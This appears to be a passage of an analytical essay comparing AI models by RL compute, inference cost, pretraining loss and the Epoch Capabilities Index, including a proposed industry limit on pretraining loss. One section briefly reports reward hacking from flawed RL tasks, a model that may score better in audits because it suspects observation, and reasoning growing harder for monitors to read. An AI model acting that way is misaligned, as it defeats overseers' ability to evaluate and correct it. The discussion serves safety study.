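OpenAI's chart for o3 gives some support, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased by four orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the rounded scores imply that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 or 7,400 times the compute, depending on the chart, so rounding to 10,000 is slightly pessimistic. Ord also notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores, which would fit if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI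 knows whether it did.

Two earlier studies estimated that a 100-fold increase in training compute, the traditional step between GPT versions, is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Squaring 1,000 gives the largest number in the argument, a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute for one GPT-sized step. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, Ord calculates that this would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity.

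At first, scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute for the gain it produced. If the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining, OpenAI used about 9% more training compute for a gain that would otherwise have tripled the compute needed for every answer. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that its reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

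### Replies to the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that these slopes are based on few data points and that better methods can change them. In one experiment, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would remove the disadvantage, because a 100-fold increase in compute would achieve what had taken a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

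Ord had pointed out that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each operation as pretraining does. In the comments on *How well does RL scale?*, the forum version of the argument, someone replied that a constant handicap would move the line sideways without making it flatter. To explain the shallow slope, the handicap would have to grow during training.

Longer answers could have this effect. When DeepSeek trained R1, its answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. This alone would halve the slope. The commenter guessed that a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, rather than a million times as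 much.

Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning lets a model do tasks that an older model couldn't do no matter how long it reasoned. Ord agreed that it raises the limit on what a model can do, but said users must usually pay for longer reasoning to reach that limit.

The general pattern that each further gain takes several times more compute than the last is much better supported than the figure of 10,000 or a million. Ord's wider conclusion that compute was running out as a source of progress also depended on pretraining having stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen fast since early 2026, which contradicts that assumption.

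### Evidence from newer models

Later training runs show that reinforcement learning can keep working well beyond its early scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model with 35 billion active parameters whose scores kept rising over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The gains were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training raised scores by about the same amount. This supports both sides, because the model kept improving but each equal gain took more training than the last.

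Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used 20 times more reinforcement learning than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training compute exceeded the base model's pretraining compute. Scores on its internal coding test kept improving, especially on hard tasks. If all the post-training was reinforcement learning and its compute only just exceeded that of pretraining, the 20-fold increase less than doubled total training compute. Another 20-fold increase would multiply the total by more than ten.

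Cursor later returned to a larger base. It built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, then announced a significantly larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute. One reason may be that pretraining and reinforcement learning help each other. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't simply make up for a poor base model with more reinforcement learning.

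The gains also depend on what is tested. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often a model succeeded on its first attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 1,024 attempts. Most often, the first figure rose and the second fell, so the model became more reliable on a narrower range of problems. On BoxNet, a task where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, both figures rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024.

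Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have changed how often the models used strategies they already had. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, but some of these strategies may have been rare rather than new. These were short training runs on small models, so the results don't show whether the same is true of frontier models.

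### One trained model, many scores

A finished model's training compute is fixed, but its score can still vary with inference compute. On AIME, o1 scored from about 20% to 80% depending on how much inference compute OpenAI allowed. A difference between two models' scores can therefore reflect a difference in the inference compute each was given.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the effects of training and longer reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He drew a line through its scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far below the line the previous Sonnet scored at its own answer length. That gap is the gain from training at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the improvement came from reasoning for up to about 30 times as long.

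| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This split assumes that the previous Sonnet was the base for the new one, and it covers only one pair of models. It also understates the role of training, because reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra tokens productively. But it shows that most of the improvement disappears if the new model has to answer as briefly as the old one.

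Running both models at several budgets and plotting each one's scores against the logarithm of cost gives a fairer comparison. The vertical gap between the lines shows which model scores higher for the same money, and the horizontal gap shows which is cheaper for the same score. Suppose model A scores 60% at $1 per task and 70% at $10, while model B scores 65% at $3. A looks better if we compare only their best scores, but it would also score about 65% at $3.

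The ranking of models can even reverse depending on the token budget. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets on a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A claim that GPT-5 is better than o1 should therefore include the token budget.

The price of a token also varies between models. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same that December, but Epoch AI puts the cost saving at only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Price is usually the best basis of comparison for a buyer, but it is less suitable for measuring technical progress because it also reflects profit margins and cheaper chips.

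### How much progress came from spending more at use

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. The cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

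They then estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant price, using models that offered the best score for their cost. Holding price constant reduced the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond from 1.30 to 0.68 in log-odds, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. The reduction was much smaller for AIME, from 2.60 to 2.20, and for SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, from 1.10 to 0.89.

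The result for GPQA Diamond depends on which models are included. Adjusting for price made no difference among the seven models that set a new record, though seven models are too few to rely on. Larger models also cost more per token, so some of the apparent effect of inference spending comes from bigger training runs.

For longer tasks, the dispute is whether AI is becoming more expensive compared with people. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching each model's horizon by the length of that horizon. At their cheapest, models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost much more near their limits, at about $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. Ord concluded that unsustainable spending drove part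 of the growth in time horizons, but warned that the OpenAI prices were estimates and might be several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a longer task should cost more, as it would with a human worker. The relevant measure is the model's cost as a fraction of the human cost. A later Redwood Research analysis found that models finished tasks near their time horizons for about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

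According to the same analysis, Ord's calculation has a problem. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the calculation divides a budget big enough for those tasks by the length of a shorter one. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needed a budget of more than $10. Counting only successes favours cheap tasks, though including failures did not produce an upward trend.

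The evidence for software tasks therefore favours Redwood Research. More spending on inference explains a good part of the progress on some exam-style tests, but it probably wasn't the main reason that models could take on longer programming work. High launch prices also tend to fall. In Epoch AI's example, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later, at the fastest rate of decline Epoch AI considers.

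### Reporting a comparison

A comparison should list pretraining, post-training and inference compute separately for each model. A developer pretrains a model once and may base several releases on it. Post-training is repeated for each release, and inference uses compute every time the model is used. The table does this for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About ten times GPT-4's compute, according to Karpathy | Undisclosed; reportedly GPT-4o's base model |
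| Post-training | Undisclosed; about 1% of pretraining in Epoch AI's example | Undisclosed; probably a much larger share |
| Inference | Short answers without a separate reasoning stage | Varies with the router and the reasoning setting |

A comparison should list each test score with the reasoning setting, the number of attempts, and the tokens or price per task. If only total training compute is available, the comparison should label it as a total and mark the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning as unknown.

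## Comparing models by pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures the result of pretraining, whatever mix of compute, algorithms and text produced it. Using it therefore avoids most of the guesswork in estimating training compute and adjusting it for efficiency. Until recently, outsiders could not use it for the main closed models because developers kept the figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the base-model losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic released its own loss curve twelve days later.

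### How to measure the loss

Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the developer keeps out of the training data so that a model can't do well by memorising the test. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI tested every model on the same fixed text, taken from its internal source code. Private code is a sensible choice because it shouldn't appear on the web pages that models learn from.

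The loss is an average of logarithms, so a reader can turn it back into a probability:

typical probability = e^(−loss)

A loss of 0.91 means that the model assigns the right token a probability of 40% on geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. These averages hide a lot of variation between tokens. Suppose half the tokens in a file are easy, such as closing brackets, and the model assigns the right token a probability of 90% on those. If it assigns 18% on the hard half, the loss is 0.91. To reach 0.76 by improving only on the hard tokens, it would have to assign 24% on them.

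The gain of seven percentage points multiplies from token to token. For a line of code with 20 tokens, the model with the lower loss assigns the exact line a probability e^(20 × 0.15), or about 20, times as high. The loss also measures compression, which is why Pachocki calls pretraining the training of a compressor. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts the two losses to 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token, so the better model could store the same code in 16% less space.

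Two models' losses per token are comparable only if the test text is the same and the tokens are the same size. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, put more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If a new tokenizer used 10% fewer tokens for the same text, the loss per token would rise by 11% even if the model predicted the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, instead of tokens, removes this problem.

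### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki links levels of loss to abilities that appeared at about the same time. The table adds the corresponding probabilities to the list in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news summary.

| Loss | Typical probability | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
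| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, later the basis of the o-series |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Later 2026 models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solving mathematical problems that had been open for years |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | None published | Unknown, possibly with no existing way to test for it |

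These links are explanations after the fact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer who knows that a model will reach 0.69 still doesn't know what it will be able to do, so the last row is hard to use.

The curve also shows that version numbers track base models poorly. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, as do GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. The loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so nearly all of the drop came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2, where the version number rose by only 0.7. The version number rose by 1.2 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with little change in loss.

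The losses support SemiAnalysis's report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series shared GPT-4o's base model. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. The losses are less consistent with the report that GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, because thezvi sees improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The report and thezvi could both be right if OpenAI continued training an older base for GPT-5.3 instead of starting again.

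Pretraining can improve even when loss stays flat. GPT-4o reached roughly the same loss as GPT-4 with what was probably a much smaller model, which made it cheaper to run. A chart of loss against date doesn't show this gain in efficiency.

The size of a drop in loss is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have on this code. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges this problem and thinks small drops near the floor could bring large gains in intelligence. The next table shows how much the floor matters for a drop from 0.91 to 0.76. Its last column uses the refitted Chinchilla formula's implication that ten times the compute reduces the part of the loss above the floor to 66% of its previous size. That formula describes loss on different text, so the figures are only illustrative.

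| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor | Reduction | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 16% | 3 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 37% | 12 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.11 | 58% | 120 times |

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and just under one year at the second. They excluded OpenAI's unreleased internal model, which had a loss of 0.732, from the fit.

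The sevenfold figure depends on how the lines are drawn. METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A cruder check using only three models still shows a big change. The loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.067 a year, roughly four times as fast, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

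More compute probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-6.2 Astra has a lower pretraining loss than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. If each further tenfold increase lowered loss by the same amount, matching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would take about 2,400 times GPT-4.5's compute, which no company could have supplied.

This calculation is very sensitive to the tokenizer. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If GPT-4.5 used the new tokenizer and each of its tokens held 3% more text, the result would drop from 2,400 times to about 75 times. If each held 10% more, it would drop to about 8 times, which OpenAI might have achieved. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates, which would largely settle the question.

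Faster research is the explanation with the biggest consequences. 杨 reports Pachocki as saying that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. If that is already driving the fall in loss, the fall could continue or speed up. Separate evidence shows that methods can improve quickly without a giant cluster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company scaled up its efficient recipe tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat every public base model on tests of loss. Magic estimates that a model that good would cost over $100 million with the methods behind leading open models. But its result doesn't show that AI was responsible, or that OpenAI made similar improvements.

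OpenAI may also have been catching up. SemiAnalysis reported that the company had pretraining problems and later fixed them, so several years of better methods and data may have reached its released models at about the same time. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.041 a year, only about twice METR's earlier rate. If catching up is the main reason for the recent fall, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Catching up seems likely to explain much of the fall, because it is otherwise hard to see why the loss stayed flat before 2026 while OpenAI was spending so heavily.

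Some of the acceleration may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out. The tokenizer change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a sudden fall in 2026, but it could have hidden earlier progress and made the contrast look sharper.

Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated across 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI's models may be more specialised in code than these models.

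OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. That could shift every loss up or down, but all the models were tested on the same text, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced a steady decline over successive releases.

### Why capability scores did not speed up as well

A better base model should usually make a better finished model, so METR expected capability scores to accelerate in 2026 too. But Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index broke from its trend when OpenAI's pretraining loss did.

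The capability index had already accelerated when pretraining loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Those models improved two to three times faster than models without a reasoning stage. The three measures emphasize mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well.

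As an explanation, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested in a note of 5 December 2026 that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens to improve their answers. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The capability indices allow flexible use of output tokens, so their scores reflect progress in both pretraining and this skill, whereas the loss reflects only pretraining. On this account, OpenAI gained mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, while its models' overall capability kept rising at about the same rate.

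The explanation fits the curves, but it requires one source of progress to slow down as the other speeds up. This is less of a coincidence than it seems, because a company moves its researchers and computers to whatever promises the best return. METR reviews such notes less than its full reports, and this note presents the explanation as a hypothesis. It would be stronger if someone tested models from both periods at a fixed number of output tokens and found an acceleration in the 2026 models.

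*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's capability scores didn't begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning, but later. If so, someone who sees only the best score from any company could mistake two separate speed-ups for a general trend.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. The table uses the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but the table gives November because Anthropic released the model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

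| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved ("3.6") | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
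| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses are not comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies used different test data. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, far below the 0.761 of GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Claude 1 was a much weaker model. Readers can still compare the shape of each curve.

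机器之心 says Anthropic's curve turned sharply downwards in 2026. For released models, this depends on the starting point. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, which also had a loss of 0.250. From April to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell only slightly faster, at about 0.022 a year. Replacing Fable 5.2 with the best internal model roughly doubles the rate, to 0.043. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It adds that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, which again suggests that OpenAI was partly catching up.

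The table also shows that loss and capability are only loosely connected from one release to the next. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 while loss fell by only 0.002, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points while loss fell by 0.011. The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. The connection is much clearer over longer periods, and the three internal models rank in the same order on both measures.

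Loss still seems to be a better guide to Anthropic's models than training compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that outsiders often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses for training. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. The central estimate for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from 2025, is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish's statement also casts doubt on the forum guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 could be an exception.

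### A common limit on loss

OpenAI published its data partly to support a policy. Cornelißen recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called in September for companies to slow AI development together, but had not specified how they would measure its pace. Pachocki suggested measuring it by pretraining loss.

Under the plan, according to 杨, companies would first publish more about their losses and work out how to compare them. They would then agree on the limits, using loss together with other measures, and on the safety milestone needed to pass each one. An example of a milestone is a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. After each milestone, the companies could agree on the next limit.

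Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't run out of difficult questions the way a benchmark can. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they get a warning before the model is finished. A limit on loss would also cover a developer that reached the frontier with little compute. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it put no limit on its internal pace.

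OpenAI's internal model had a pretraining loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At METR's faster rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older rate, it would reach 0.70 in about one and a half years and 0.68 in two and a half. Companies that want to agree on a limit in that range may therefore have very little time.

Companies' losses are hard to compare when their test sets differ, but they may still be useful. thezvi argues that figures that aren't comparable across companies would be acceptable at first, because the most useful information is how each company's models change over time. Each company could have a limit on its own scale, but it would be hard to decide which loss on Anthropic's data is as strict as, say, 0.70 on OpenAI's. An outside evaluator could run both companies' base models on the same new text and measure the loss per byte.

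### What a limit would leave out

Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful research tool and can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The biggest is that loss leaves out most of the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models make this very clear.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
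| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Loss predicted scores better among models without a separate reasoning stage. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. So loss can rank models reasonably well when their post-training is similar, but not when one has had far more reinforcement learning than the other.

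Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text written after the models' training data ended, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted:

capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

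The coefficient c, the yearly gain for models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%).

If the same held for closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, so a gain that now takes one year would take almost two. The formula explains 90% of the variation in these models' scores, and the result hardly changed with the type of text. Using only one company's models could change the result more, but still within the margins of error.

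The 52% figure is much less certain to apply under a real limit. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which could raise the figure. But open-weight developers can train on answers from stronger closed models. If some of the 6.9 points came from training on models whose own base models were improving, a limit on everyone would remove part of that gain. Ivanov doesn't claim that the result applies to closed models, and thinks even a halving might be worthwhile.

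The second drawback Kaplan gives is that companies could make their loss look worse without making their products worse. According to 机器之心, a developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) towards the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text with that letter is infinite, but it could still be highly capable.

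Customers don't pay for a low loss, so such changes would cost a company almost nothing. Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to manipulate, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores. This is mostly right, but a company could also lower a score by testing with a small token budget.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put smaller base models through more intense reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers intended.

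Anthropic gave early evidence from four models that went through post-training together. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models built on larger and stronger base models behaved better. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better when it thinks it is being observed. Four models from one company are not enough to show that the pattern is general.

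OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan accepts that this is a risk but expects better pretraining to produce better monitoring models too. The case for limiting pretraining depends heavily on which effect is stronger, which nobody has shown.

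Kaplan would instead keep loss as an early warning and also track measures such as capability after post-training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models directly, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to allow. Kaplan also supports waiting some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, to give evaluators time to test it.

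## Checking the rankings against measured capability

Version numbers, training compute and pretraining loss are indirect evidence of what a finished model can do. Benchmarks test this directly, but each can compare only a limited range of models. A test that separated GPT-3 from its rivals is too easy for GPT-5, while GPT-3 would score close to zero on a test hard enough for GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, old and new, into one scale.

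### How the index works

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score approaches 100% as capability rises above that difficulty and zero as capability falls below it. The slope sets how sharply the score changes with capability.

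The paper gives GPT-4 a capability score of 1.60, GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65. WinoGrande, an easy test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula gives the three models 83%, 89% and 93%. A hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5 would separate them more clearly, with scores of 1%, 11% and 68%.

Nobody can observe these values, so software adjusts them together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both sets of benchmarks.

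The data determine only relative positions, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI therefore had to choose reference points for the ECI. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one unit in the paper equal to about 24 ECI points.

The method uses no information about compute, loss or release date, so it is a fair check on all of them. Its biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. This works reasonably well, since the formula explains 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern.

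The paper also estimates how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones, such as the roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found, but broadly consistent with them.

Individual models can differ by much more than any yearly rate suggests. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scores 136.8 on the ECI, less than a point below GPT-4.5, although OpenAI trained it with roughly a thousandth of the compute and released it only five months later. Much of that gap probably comes from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked.

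### The GPT releases compared

ECI scores change as Epoch AI adds results and revises its method, so a comparison should use a single edition. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, while *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports 169. The next table uses the edition based on data from 1 September 2026. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates and the losses are OpenAI's. The table leaves out Turbo, mini, Pro and Codex versions, and a dash means no usable figure is available.

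| Release | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Pretraining loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | About 0.91 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 to 5 × 10^25 | 0.904 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 0.876 | 137.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | – | – | 137.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | – | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | – | – | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | Similar to GPT-4 | 153.3 |
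| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | – | – | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | Similar to GPT-4.5 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | – | 161.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – | 0.761 | – |

The ten models with an ECI score form 45 pairs. A measure gets a pair wrong if it ranks the two models in the opposite order to the ECI. Models whose losses are within 0.01 of each other count as tied on loss, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o count as tied on both version number and compute.

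| Measure | Pairs it can rank | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | 44 | 1 |
| Release date | 45 | 2 |
| Training compute | 5 | 1 |
| Pretraining loss | 6 | 1 |

Ranking by version number makes only one error, which is to put GPT-5.1 above GPT-5, and those two are less than half a point apart, well within the margin of error. Later editions would not change this much. GPT-6 Astra took first place when it came out, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the top pair on the index.

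Ranking GPT models by release date predicts capability almost as well as ranking them by version number. Newer models are nearly always better, and OpenAI mostly numbers them in order, so any label that increased with each release would do about as well. The version number's record is therefore weak evidence that the number itself carries information about capability.

Ranking models by training compute or by loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5 and had a lower loss than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 went through much more reinforcement learning and scored at least 12 points higher. Loss can also be similar for models with very different capabilities, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which scored 27 points apart.

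Five or six pairs are too few to judge a measure by. For compute, a larger check is possible with models from several companies:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
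| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 146.9 |

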